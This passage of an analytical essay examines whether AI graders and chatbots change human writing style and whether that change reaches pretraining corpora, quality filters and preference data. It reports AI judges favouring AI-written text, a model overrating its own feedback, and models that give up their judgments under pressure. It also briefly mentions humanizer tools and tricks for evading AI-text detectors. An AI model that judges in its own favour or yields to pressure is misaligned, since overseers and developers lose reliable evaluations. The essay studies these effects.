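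The commercial products that colleges buy do better. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, Pangram and GPTZero, on 642 published abstracts. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. They flagged 15 and 9 percent, respectively, of those from 2023 to 2025, but some of those authors had probably used AI, so these figures aren't error rates.

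Even a detector with a low error rate can wrongly flag many assignments at a large university. *Accused* (2023), a study of how students respond to allegations of using ChatGPT, gives the example of a university where 20,000 students each hand in 20 assignments a year. A detector with no false positives among 306 abstracts could still have a true false positive rate of about 1 percent, which would mean 4,000 wrong flags a year at that university. A rate of one in 5,000 would still mean 80.

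Karr and colleagues also had a model polish each abstract, a kind of help many institutions would allow. Pangram flagged 64 percent of the polished older abstracts and 80 percent of the newer ones, while GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 percent. When the researchers ran AI-written and AI-polished abstracts through a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI text, the detectors caught fewer than 4 percent. A student who admits to having a model polish her own work could therefore be at more risk than one who has a chatbot write everything and then disguises it.

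Abstracts with more long and academic words tended to get higher AI-detection scores, and the humanizer's versions had fewer of both. The GRE's e-rater rewards long words, so a student facing both e-rater and an AI detector would have a reason to use long words for e-rater and avoid them for the detector. She might write differently for each, in which case neither would have permanently changed her style.

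There is little evidence on what students do to avoid false accusations of using AI. In the accounts that *Accused* collected, 78 percent of the accused students said the accusation was false. People were already sharing tricks for evading detectors, such as randomly varying sentence length and inserting typos, but mostly to disguise AI text. In the small experiment where writers were warned about a detector, their style didn't clearly change. Nobody appears to have surveyed students about whether they write more plainly, or leave mistakes in, to avoid a false accusation. A cheap survey could ask students what they changed, whether they had used AI on that assignment, and whether they knew a detector would check it.

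If many students do this, detectors would push human prose away from AI style, which would work against the loop. Students' writing could still become more alike if they all adopted the same tricks for sounding human.

### Why these trends don't isolate grading

The biggest changes in this evidence happened where AI graders had little or no role. Nobody grades podcasts, teaching assistants graded the Carnegie Mellon reports, and people still review most conference papers, even if some now let a chatbot write the review. So chatbots can change how people write and speak without any washback, and finding chatbot-like prose in a school that uses an LLM grader wouldn't show that the grader caused it.

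*Impact of ChatGPT on the writing style of condensed matter physicists* (2024) used a method called difference-in-differences to compare how abstracts by native and non-native English speakers changed after ChatGPT came out. Relative to the native speakers' abstracts, the non-native speakers' abstracts had fewer writing errors and used fewer rare words after the release. This is fairly good evidence that ChatGPT was responsible, since a general change in physics writing should have affected both groups. But the study can't show whether the physicists used ChatGPT or were influenced by reading its prose, and it didn't examine grading.

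To isolate the effect of grading, researchers would need to compare groups that differ in whether an AI grades them and in as little else as possible. Without random assignment, the best opportunity would come from comparable schools that introduce AI scoring in different years. Suppose 90 schools plan to adopt the same LLM grader, 30 each year for three years. Every spring, starting before the first schools switch, all their students write an ungraded essay by hand under supervision. After the first year, researchers find the following share of essays with the thesis in the first sentence.

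| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools that switched | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| Schools still waiting | 41% | 48% | +7 points |

Students in the waiting schools also use chatbots and read AI prose, so their 7-point rise is an estimate of the effect of everything except the grader. The remaining 8 points would be washback. If the waiting schools show a similar jump just after they switch a year later, coincidence becomes a much less likely explanation.

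The estimate assumes that the two groups would have changed equally if neither had switched. That assumption could fail if the first schools to buy an AI grader are also the most enthusiastic about chatbots. Supervision prevents students from using chatbots while they write the essay, but not during the year before, so researchers would need to ask students how much they use AI and how much AI-written text they read. The schools would also have to keep the same prompts and rubrics. In later years, the comparison group should include only schools that have not yet switched, because students in schools that have already switched may still be adapting.

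Changes in how states grade essays mostly don't let us separate the effect of automated scoring from that of ChatGPT. Texas adopted automated scoring statewide in December 2023, just before "delve" peaked in academic abstracts, so a comparison of Texas essays before and after would mix the two effects. New Hampshire's return to human grading in 2024 looks more promising, because other states kept their engines and can serve as a comparison, and students write state tests under supervision. But New Hampshire also had new writing prompts, which can change how students write.

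## Does the changed writing enter pretraining data?

Even a well-run comparison of schools could show only that an AI grader changed how students write. Later models can learn from that change only if the students' prose enters their pretraining data. Most coursework is never published, so probably little of it enters directly. Much more AI-written text than coursework reaches the web, and the filters developers use to select pages may be more likely to keep prose that resembles a model's, whoever wrote it.

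### How student prose could get there

The most obvious route into pretraining data is the public web. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has been archiving public web pages since 2008, and developers build many pretraining datasets by filtering its archive. Its crawler can copy an essay that a school posts on a public page or a student puts on her blog, but nothing behind a login.

Research papers are easier to collect. Bentley and colleagues used an openly available file covering more than 2.7 million arXiv submissions, and a developer could use it too. But most of the researchers who wrote those submissions finished school long before LLM graders existed, so washback from school can't have affected their prose much, although some of them may now write with AI reviewers in mind.

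Researchers also share collections of student essays, but these are tiny compared with pretraining corpora. Kucia and colleagues tested LLM graders on nearly 40,000 essays. If those essays averaged 400 words, they would total 16 million words, or about 21 million tokens (words or pieces of words) at four tokens for every three words. FineWeb, an open corpus of English web pages, contains 15 trillion tokens, according to *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), so the essays would add about one part in 700,000.

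Schools or software companies could license student work to an AI developer, if their contracts and privacy law allow it. Students can also supply drafts by pasting them into a chatbot whose terms let the company train on conversations. These conversations could contain a lot of graded prose, since students tend to paste in the drafts they most want to improve. But outsiders can't count these drafts because chat logs are private, and a developer might use conversations only in the later stages of training.

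The remaining route into pretraining data is what students later write in public. Suppose Ruth, the invented student, writes twenty 500-word essays a year for seven years, or 70,000 words of graded prose. If one essay in a hundred ends up on a public page, 700 of those words could enter a corpus. If she then posts five 60-word comments a week on a public forum for ten years, she adds about 150,000 words. The habits she learned from graded writing could therefore affect a corpus far more through her later comments than through her essays, but only if those habits last, and there is little evidence that they do.

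### How much of the web is AI-written?

No one has published a count of writing that has changed because of AI grading. But researchers have counted AI-written and AI-edited text, which at least shows how much text in a model-preferred style a crawler now collects.

In the largest count, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24 percent of pages in the last snapshot contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

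An estimate like this has to correct for the detector's mistakes. If P is the true share of AI pages, then

share flagged = P × hit rate + (1 − P) × false alarm rate

and therefore

P = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate)

If a detector flags 20 percent of pages, catches 70 percent of AI text and wrongly flags 5 percent of human text, the true share of AI text is 0.15/0.65, or about 23 percent. Visokay and colleagues used a version of this correction that lets the error rates vary by kind of page. Their main detector, Open Pangram, caught about 72 percent of fully AI-written English text in one benchmark. On pages from before 2022, when almost any flag must be a mistake, it flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages and 28.5 percent of pages that mixed English with another language. Their second detector did hardly better than chance on real web pages, so the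 estimate depends mostly on Open Pangram. The reported interval of 22.9 to 24.4 percent probably understates the uncertainty.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, found signs of substantial AI writing or editing on 10 percent of English-language pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues, using the same archive and main detector, put the share at 33 percent for English-only pages a month later.

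Correcting for missed pages explains only part of that gap. Pew Research Center's detector flagged around 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, according to the methodology page of *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* At that false alarm rate, the detector would have had to miss more than 70 percent of AI pages to flag only 10 percent of all pages when the true share was 33 percent. More likely, the two teams used different thresholds for counting a page as AI-written. Visokay and colleagues' threshold produced more false alarms on old pages, so it probably also caught more pages that AI had only lightly edited. They also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. For English pages in mid-2026, any estimate from a tenth to a third is defensible, depending on how much AI editing counts.

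New pages contain more AI text than old ones. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, 2026) used the Internet Archive to sample newly published English-language sites and found that, by mid-2025, about 35 percent were classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Bestvater and colleagues also got about 35 percent for pages published since ChatGPT's release, but only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date, and the dated pages may not be typical.

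Newspapers contain less AI-generated text. In the summer of 2025, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,507 articles from 1,528 papers through the commercial Pangram detector, which flagged 9.1 percent as partly or wholly AI-generated. An independent test had found that Pangram's false alarm rate was 0.08 percent. At that rate, about 150 of the roughly 17,000 flags would be wrong. It is harder to rule out that Pangram missed AI-generated articles. GPTZero, another detector, gave the same label to 98 percent of the articles that Pangram labeled human but only 78 percent of those it labeled AI-generated. Some of the researchers work for Pangram.

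| Study | What it counted | When | AI-written or AI-edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated English pages published since ChatGPT | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English sites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
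| Russell and colleagues | US newspaper articles | Summer 2025 | 9% |

The share of AI text varies widely between sites. Visokay and colleagues estimate 29.5 percent for .com pages but only 6.1 percent for .edu, which American colleges use. The share was 11.6 percent on the few hundred sites with the most important links pointing to them, compared with 27.5 percent on the least connected sites. A developer who takes pages at random will therefore get more AI text than one who favors well-known sites. But well-known sites contain AI text too. As early as 2024, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff found in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* that detectors set to a 1 percent false alarm rate flagged over 5 percent of new English Wikipedia articles.

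All these counts leave out most of the places where Ruth would write. Common Crawl misses much of social media, and a forum thread with one AI-written comment counts as a single page. Her letter to the local paper is better covered. The rate of articles flagged for AI use was 9.3 percent at papers with a circulation under 100,000, compared with 1.7 percent at larger ones. At three national papers, opinion pieces were about six times as likely as news articles to be flagged.

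AI style is reaching web crawls. On pages published since ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026, and constructions like "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.9 to 2.4. It is less clear that the web is losing stylistic variety. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written sites were more alike in meaning than other sites, with an average similarity of 0.070 compared with 0.053. They found no significant link between the amount of AI text in a month's sample and how alike its writing styles were, although 83 percent of the Americans they surveyed believed that individual styles were disappearing. However, with only about three years of monthly samples, a correlation had to exceed roughly a third to be significant, and theirs was 0.24.

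### Why a learned style is harder to find

Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, point out that AI detection can mean determining either whether a person produced a passage or whether the passage resembles human text. To study the difference, they had 99 people write more than 350 texts, most of them with an LLM, and recorded every edit and prompt. They found that detectors often work well for one definition of AI text and badly for others.

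Text copied from a chatbot is written by AI and usually resembles other AI text. Prose that people write themselves can also resemble AI text if they have learned its style. If Ruth writes a tidy, signposted letter without help, it may read more like a chatbot's text than like what people wrote in 2015. A detector that flags the letter is wrong about who wrote it, and one that passes it doesn't show that her writing has changed. Researchers therefore can't use either result to measure how much learned AI style the web contains.

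Detectors learn what human prose looks like from examples, which become outdated as people's writing changes. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) trained an existing method for estimating the share of AI text on scientific abstracts from 2010, then applied it to abstracts from 2020. The method estimated that LLMs had written 15.1 percent of the sentences, when the true figure must have been close to zero. Ordinary changes in scientific writing over those ten years caused the overestimate.

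The same problem could affect the counts of AI text on the web. Visokay and colleagues measured the detectors' false alarms on pages from before 2022. If people have since picked up a chatbot's habits, the detectors will now wrongly flag more human pages. The statistical model allows for some change in the error rates, but there were no recent pages known to be written by humans on which to measure that change. Part of the 24 percent could therefore be human writing in a style learned from AI. The estimate could also be too low, because the two detectors tend to miss the same AI text.

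Collecting new human examples is expensive. Ren and colleagues note that researchers may have to pay people to write and also make sure that they don't use an LLM. A trial of AI grading could end with supervised essays, which would prevent LLM use and let researchers measure a learned style without an AI-text detector.

### How a quality filter works

Reaching the crawl isn't enough, because developers throw most of it away. FineWeb-Edu, an open corpus made from FineWeb, is the best-known example of how they choose. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, describe the method, which works like this:

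1. A large language model, Llama-3-70B, reads a sample of web pages and grades each from 0 to 5 for educational value, following written criteria.
2. A much smaller model, with about 110 million parameters, learns to predict those grades from the text. Running the large model on billions of pages would cost too much.
3. The small model scores every page in the collection.
4. The developers keep the pages that score above a threshold, usually 3, and drop the rest.

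The second step resembles the way a state trains an essay-scoring engine, except that the filter learns from a model's scores instead of human ones. In effect, an LLM grades web pages, and a program that needs less computing power learns to imitate its grading.

Developers use filters like this because they work. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on several tests of knowledge and reasoning than models trained on unfiltered data. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz list Nemotron-CC and DCLM among the large datasets that rely on a trained quality filter, and Llama 3, EuroLLM and SmolLM3 among the models that do. In late 2025 researchers extended the approach to Romanian. So this kind of filtering is still in use, at least among developers who publish their methods, which the companies behind the strongest models mostly don't.

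### Do filters prefer model-like text?

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested whether presentation alone could get a page through a filter. They had Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 pages from FineWeb in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same, and scored both versions with three filters. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the other two filters' averages rose by slightly more. At the usual threshold of 3, FineWeb-Edu accepted about 6 percent of the rewritten pages whose originals had scored 2 or lower (the paper's abstract says about 7 percent). Scores rose in all 26 subject areas they checked.

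This is good evidence that the filters respond to how a page is written. It doesn't show that AI prose as such scores higher, because every rewritten page was both written by a model and styled like Wikipedia. A person who rewrote the pages in the same style might have raised the scores just as much. Some of the increase could also be justified, if the rewriting made messy pages easier to learn from.

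The small filter is only part of the problem. When three people graded each of 100 pages by the same written criteria, the large model's scores averaged 0.77 points higher than theirs. But the researchers had picked the pages whose filter scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

Some filters could learn to prefer model-written text more directly, because they are trained with it as an example of good writing. *GneissWeb* (2025) trained one of its filters on 200,000 good documents and 200,000 bad ones. Of the good documents, 190,000 were textbooks, blog posts and stories written by a model called Mixtral. The other 10,000 were web pages that a larger Mixtral model had scored highly, and the bad documents were all web pages that it had scored low. Since 95 percent of the good documents were model-written, the filter could do very well in training just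 by learning to recognize Mixtral's prose. DCLM's filter has a similar design. According to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025), it uses model-generated instruction data as its good examples and ordinary web text as its bad ones.

A judging model can also pass on odder preferences. In *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o mini label individual lines of web text, and it sometimes marked mild language such as "shut up" as toxic. They corrected some of these labels by hand. A preference for tidy paragraphs would be harder to notice, because a tidy paragraph doesn't look like an error.

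The best counter-evidence comes from a study of YouTube comments. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran human comments from 2018 and 2019 and several sets of AI-written ones through a series of filters modeled on GneissWeb's and Nvidia's. Human comments passed about as often as the most varied AI comments, which came from many models writing about different aspects of each video. The filters removed a larger share of the less varied AI sets. They also gave human and AI comments similar scores for educational value.

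One reason may be that such pipelines remove near-duplicates before they score anything. A filter can therefore favor a model's style in a single page, even though the pipeline has already removed other pages that make the same points in the same way. Comments are also a weak test of whether filters favor polished prose, since nearly all of them scored low for educational value.

Ruth's letter about the pool might not pass the filter either. The average FineWeb page scores only 1.2, and a local argument that opens with her brother learning to float isn't obviously educational. Moving the thesis to the top might add a few tenths of a point, which would rarely be enough to reach 3. The filter would therefore exclude much everyday writing whether or not AI grading had changed it. Washback is more likely to enter the training data through explanatory writing, such as a guide to how towns pay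 for pools, because a small gain is more likely to bring its score up to 3.

### A worked example

A rough calculation shows how much washback and filtering could each matter. The inputs are invented. Suppose that 20 percent of a corpus is recent human text, that AI grading affected 30 percent of the people who wrote it, and that each of them moved 0.5 standard deviations towards model-preferred style. The average style of the corpus then moves by

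0.20 × 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.03 standard deviations

This is a tiny change. By comparison, if a quarter of the corpus were AI-written, and that text were one standard deviation further towards the style than the rest, the average would move by 0.25 standard deviations.

Now suppose a developer keeps only the 10 percent of pages with the highest quality scores, and that these scores have a correlation of 0.3 with model-preferred style. Assume too that style and score both follow normal distributions and are linearly related. The top 10 percent of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so the style of the pages that remain moves by

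0.3 × 1.755 ≈ 0.53 standard deviations

The filter would have this effect even if no student's work had ever been graded by AI and no pages were written by AI, because it can select pages by people who already wrote that way. Including washback raises the total to only about 0.56. A correlation of just 0.02 between quality score and style would be enough for the filter to match the effect of washback.

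Under the same assumptions, the filter also reduces the variance in style among the pages it keeps by about 7 percent. Its main effect is to shift the average style.

Real data would be messier, because filter scores bunch up at the low end and few features of prose follow a bell curve. The correlation between style and score matters most. The rewriting experiment shows what happens when a model rewrites a page, but it doesn't measure that correlation across the existing web. The correlation could also come from subject matter. If science pages are both more formal and more educational, a filter that ignored style would still produce a more formal corpus.

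### What developers could do

The simplest protection is old text. A page that Common Crawl copied in 2021 can't contain anything from ChatGPT, even if the page has no date. Developers can't train only on old pages, because models need to know about recent events and human language keeps changing. But they could use the old pages as a reference, and check whether the style of each new corpus is moving away from them. They couldn't tell from a difference alone what caused it, as the abstracts from 2010 and 2020 show.

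Archives of the same people's writing over many years would help with that. Cao, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text*, collected 6,086 documents by 412 authors and had models write a matching series for each author. The human writing changed more in meaning and emotional tone from year to year than the models' writing did, and a classifier could tell the two apart with 94 percent accuracy from the pattern of variation alone. This suggests that a writer's earlier work can reveal things that a single page can't, though it wouldn't directly identify a person who had learned an AI style.

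Another proposal is to record where text comes from. Dolezal and colleagues suggest cryptographic proof of human origin, similar to C2PA, a standard for attaching a signed history to a file. A writing program could record which words a person typed and which came from a model, much as Dycke and colleagues did in their experiment. Developers could then leave out AI-written passages or give them less weight. But people could cheat by retyping a chatbot's answer, and most text on the web would still lack such a record for years.

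Provenance records would not identify washback. If Ruth types every word of her letter, it would be accurately recorded as human-written, even if she learned its whole structure from an LLM grader. But the records would help separate AI-assisted writing from the rest, so researchers could see how much of the change in style remains in writing done without AI assistance.

Developers could test the filter before using it by scoring pages that say the same thing in several styles, some written by people and some by models. The human-written versions would show whether the filter rewards Wikipedia's style or a model's. If it favors a style that doesn't make a page more useful, developers could sort the corpus into bands by style and keep the highest-scoring 10 percent of each band. In the worked example, this would remove the 0.53 shift and leave the 0.03 from washback.

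Balancing the selection by style might make the training data less useful, because clear organization may be part of what makes a page good to learn from. A developer could test this by training two small models, one on the ordinary selection and one on the balanced selection, and checking whether the second does worse.

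## Does the shift reach the preference data used to train models?

Developers collect preference data by paying people to compare answers, then train models on the results. If AI grading has changed what these people think good writing looks like, it could influence later models even if they never publish anything. In pretraining, a model can learn from a school essay only if the essay reaches a public page and passes a quality filter. AI preferences may also enter the data more directly, because raters may let a chatbot make the comparisons and developers may replace raters with AI judges.

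### From one choice to a habit

Ruth, the invented student, now compares chatbot answers at work. A user has asked whether a town should keep its swimming pool. Answer A says in its first sentence that the town should keep the pool, then gives three reasons. Answer B makes the same case but opens with a family that swims there. Ruth picks A, and her choice affects the chatbot in three steps.

1. The reward model starts with equal scores for both answers. Because Ruth picked A, training raises A's score and lowers B's.
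2. The label doesn't include Ruth's reasons, so the reward model may credit anything that distinguishes A from B, such as the early recommendation or the number of reasons. Over thousands of comparisons, features that winners share gain credit and accidental differences mostly cancel out.
3. The developer trains the chatbot on these scores, so it becomes more likely to start with a recommendation.

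*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common alternative that skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the labels. Either way, developers usually limit how far training can move the chatbot from its earlier behavior. If β is the strength of that limit, then at the end of ideal training

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

With β at 1, a chatbot that wrote both kinds of answer equally often before training would end up matching the raters' split. A smaller β exaggerates the split. Suppose 52.4 percent of raters prefer A, odds of 1.10 to 1. If β is 0.1, training raises those odds to the tenth power, or about 2.6 to 1, and the chatbot writes like A 72 percent of the time. Real training may stop short of this, but it can still turn a barely noticeable preference among raters into an obvious one in the chatbot's writing.

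This makes preference data more sensitive to washback than a pretraining corpus, where the earlier worked example gave a shift of only 0.03 standard deviations. Suppose AI grading has affected a fifth of raters, who pick the thesis-first answer 60 percent of the time, while the other raters are still evenly split. Then 52 percent of all choices favor thesis-first answers, and with β at 0.1 the chatbot gives them 69 percent of the time.

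Collecting more labels wouldn't remove the shift. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), a theoretical paper about raters under stress, explains that averaging removes errors that differ from rater to rater but not a shift that many raters share. A taste that thousands of raters learned from the same grader would be a shared shift.

### Did the style begin as human taste?

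The figure of 52.4 percent comes from a real experiment on why chatbots overuse certain words. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020. One version had only been pretrained, and the other had also been trained on preference data. The verb "underscore" appeared about 4 times per million words in the first version's text and 125 times in the second's. Of 32 words that earlier research had identified as typical of chatbots, 28 were more common in the second version's text.

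The two versions also differ in other ways, such as training to follow instructions, so Juzek and Ward tested whether people prefer these words. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. Participants saw pairs of model-written abstracts with the same content and nearly the same length, but one abstract in each pair contained many more of the favored words. Participants chose that abstract 52.4 percent of the time.

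The evidence for this preference is weaker than it looks. Juzek and Ward's main test treats about 4,000 ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs and there were only 30 pairs in all. They also ran a regression that allows for this, but it tested whether the preference rate differed from zero rather than from 50 percent, the rate that would mean no preference. The regression's figures imply a 95 percent interval from about 49 to 55.5 percent, which includes 50 percent.

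When the wordier abstract included "nuanced", however, people chose it only 46.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.5 percent for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward, who noticed this only afterwards, suggest that the word may have stood out, as "delve" does. If so, raters might stop favoring a chatbot's words once they recognize them.

If the overall preference is real, the style partly began as human taste, and training exaggerated it. Most of the words were already becoming more common before chatbots existed. Anderson and colleagues also cite research that traces chatbots' heavy use of lists and bold text to human feedback. An LLM grader that rewards this style might then be rewarding a stronger version of people's own preferences. But it is uncertain whose preferences these are. Juzek and Ward can't tell whether the preference comes from the raters' age, their dialect or the task itself.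 People who skim an unfamiliar abstract may take formal words as a sign of quality but might not want to read such prose for pleasure.

### Have readers' preferences changed?

AI grading can reach preference data through raters like Ruth only if it changes what people prefer, not just what they write. There seems to be no direct evidence that exposure to AI prose makes readers like that style more or less. The podcast studies and the experiment on copying a chatbot's words measured only what people said, and someone can pick up "delve" without liking it or enjoy tidy answers without ever writing one.

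Several studies show that many people like AI prose now. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), participants wrote a paragraph giving their opinion, then edited an AI version until they were satisfied with it. They preferred the AI version in 63 percent of 4,503 cases. In just over half of those cases, they said it expressed their opinion better than their own paragraph. But a single round of testing can't show whether people would have felt the same in 2021.

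Readers' preferences seem to depend on their background. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), people with graduate training in creative writing preferred human prose to prose from a model given ordinary prompts, while other college-educated readers preferred the model's. After the researchers trained the model on an author's complete works, both groups preferred its prose. The initial difference between the groups fits the idea that schooling shapes taste, but people who enroll in a writing program probably had different tastes to begin with.

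Exposure could also make people tired of AI prose, particularly if they dislike text they believe a machine wrote. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025) tested for this dislike with passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and GPT-4's versions of them. Some of the 556 participants saw no labels, some saw true ones and some saw false ones. People rated passages labeled as AI-written less favorably, and 13 models showed an even stronger effect.

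Readers have to guess whether a person or an AI wrote unlabeled text. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) found that raters preferred human text when they could clearly identify it, and otherwise tended to prefer AI text. But that comparison had only three raters for Russian and two for Arabic. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems and then guessed who had written them. They more often attributed the poems they liked to people, even though the AI poems got higher ratings overall. Readers may therefore sincerely dislike AI writing and still rate it highly when they don't recognize it.

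Recognizing AI writing doesn't always put people off, though. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 raters compared AI answers with real answers from an online platform. They thought the AI answer sounded less human in 93.3 percent of comparisons, yet preferred it in 60.4 percent. Authorship may matter less to people when they read a useful answer than when they read a poem.

This dislike of machine authorship may have little effect in ordinary preference work. Ruth knows that a chatbot wrote both answers, so the dislike gives her no reason to choose one over the other unless one sounds more like a machine. Her choices would then push the next model away from its predecessor's style.

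### When raters ask a chatbot

Ruth's taste doesn't affect the preference data if she pastes both answers into a chatbot and submits its choice. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33 to 46 percent of crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, used an LLM when asked to summarize medical abstracts.

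The researchers and several colleagues then repeated the task on Prolific, a platform that academics often use. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated that around 30 percent of workers there used an LLM. The share fell to 16 percent when the researchers asked workers not to use one and showed them the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy the text. Summaries that seemed AI-written kept more of the important keywords but were much more alike than the others.

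Those figures are now old, and newer ones vary widely. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for people who use a chatbot to write their survey answers. They ran the same short survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, recorded what people copied and pasted, and flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a larger study that looked instead for chatbots that complete whole surveys. It flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies and 16 percent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for that study and built its detector.

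Some LLM-written text does get into data sets. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 38 of whom had done so to train machine learning models. Forty-four had seen answers they believed an LLM had written, and six of those researchers kept the answers without marking them. Nine people admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

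None of these studies measured how often people use a chatbot to choose between two answers. Clicking A or B takes less effort than writing a summary, so raters have less to gain from a chatbot's help. But comparing two long answers about tax law is tedious, and a click leaves no text that could reveal the chatbot. Some people who use chatbots may still do the clicking themselves. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67 percent of suspected LLM users passed an easy multiple-choice reading check, compared with 91 percent of the others. Chatbots could answer it correctly, so those who failed were probably clicking carelessly themselves. Labels made this way would add noise to preference data without shifting it toward a chatbot's choices.

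Some projects deliberately show people a model's suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this with 410 people labeling text in subjective tasks. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they made them feel more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. Models tested against these labels scored higher, in some cases dramatically. A developer who checked an AI judge against such labels could therefore overestimate how well it matches the judgments people would make without suggestions.

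### When a model makes the labels

The third route is for a developer to have an LLM, rather than people, compare the answers, which is faster and cheaper. Any preference the LLM has for model-like prose then goes directly into the labels, even if students have learned nothing from AI grading.

The clearest evidence that AI judges favor AI text more than people do comes from the product descriptions that Żatuchin reanalyzed, where models chose GPT-4's version at least twice as often as people did. Part of such a preference may be deserved, and only the part that people don't share is bias. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, a model overrated its own feedback, but human experts also rated that feedback higher on average than comments from nine teaching assistants.

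Jordan and colleagues had an OpenAI model compare AI feedback on GRE essays with the published human commentaries. The OpenAI model rated feedback from a small Google model as more helpful than the commentaries for 92 percent of the essays. The Google model's feedback was slightly shorter on average, so a simple preference for long text can't explain this result. However, the human commentaries explained why each essay got its score, while the OpenAI model rated how well the feedback would help a student. No people made the same comparisons, so we can't tell how much of the 92 percent is due to bias.

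Comparisons between human and AI text also don't show how a judge would choose between two AI answers. That choice matters most here because both answers in preference data usually come from models. A judge that favors AI text over human text would push later models further towards AI style only if it also favored the more AI-like answer in such pairs. Researchers could check this by having people and AI judges compare pairs of model answers that differ only in style.

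### How stable is a preference?

Even when raters don't use a chatbot, their labels may not show what they would like to read. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) ran five studies with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. People changed their decisions when they knew their choices would train an AI, and the change persisted over time. In the caption experiment, people wrote differently for ChatGPT, and raters may similarly choose differently for a model in training. Ruth might enjoy the answer about the family more but pick the tidy one because she thinks a chatbot should write tidily. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens when people judge prose.

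Raters may not have firm preferences. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot answers and then explain their choice. In 200 cases, they were shown the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants missed 91 percent of these swaps, and many defended the answer they had rejected. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but then praised the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, for its accuracy.

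This suggests that many of the choices didn't mean much to the people who made them. It doesn't mean that 91 percent of labels are wrong, because people had made real choices before the swap and may have trusted the page more than their memory. AI judges aren't a simple fix. Most of the 15 models that Wu tested noticed when he calmly told them they had chosen the other answer, but when he explicitly pressured them to change their minds, the typical model gave in 91 percent of the time. However, a judge that only labels data would rarely face such pressure.

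Other raters contradict themselves without being tricked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found one who had rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a friendly reply, as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. When they removed the least consistent raters from another data set, which rates how harmful requests are, the majority verdict changed for 18.6 percent of requests. The inconsistent raters had been more lenient on average. This result concerns harm and not style, but it shows that unreliable raters can shift a result in one direction.

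Carelessness can also increase the relative influence of style. Liu, Wang and colleagues model a careless rater as someone who flips a coin, which would weaken every preference equally. But a rater who skims may still notice how an answer looks. Suppose careful raters choose the more accurate of two answers 80 percent of the time, and all raters choose the tidier of two equally accurate answers 55 percent of the time. The reward model learns a score gap of 1.39 for accuracy and 0.20 for tidiness, a ratio of about seven to one. If half the raters skim and can't judge accuracy, the more accurate answer wins only 65 percent of the time. The gap for accuracy falls to 0.62 while the gap for tidiness stays at 0.20, so the ratio falls to about three to one.

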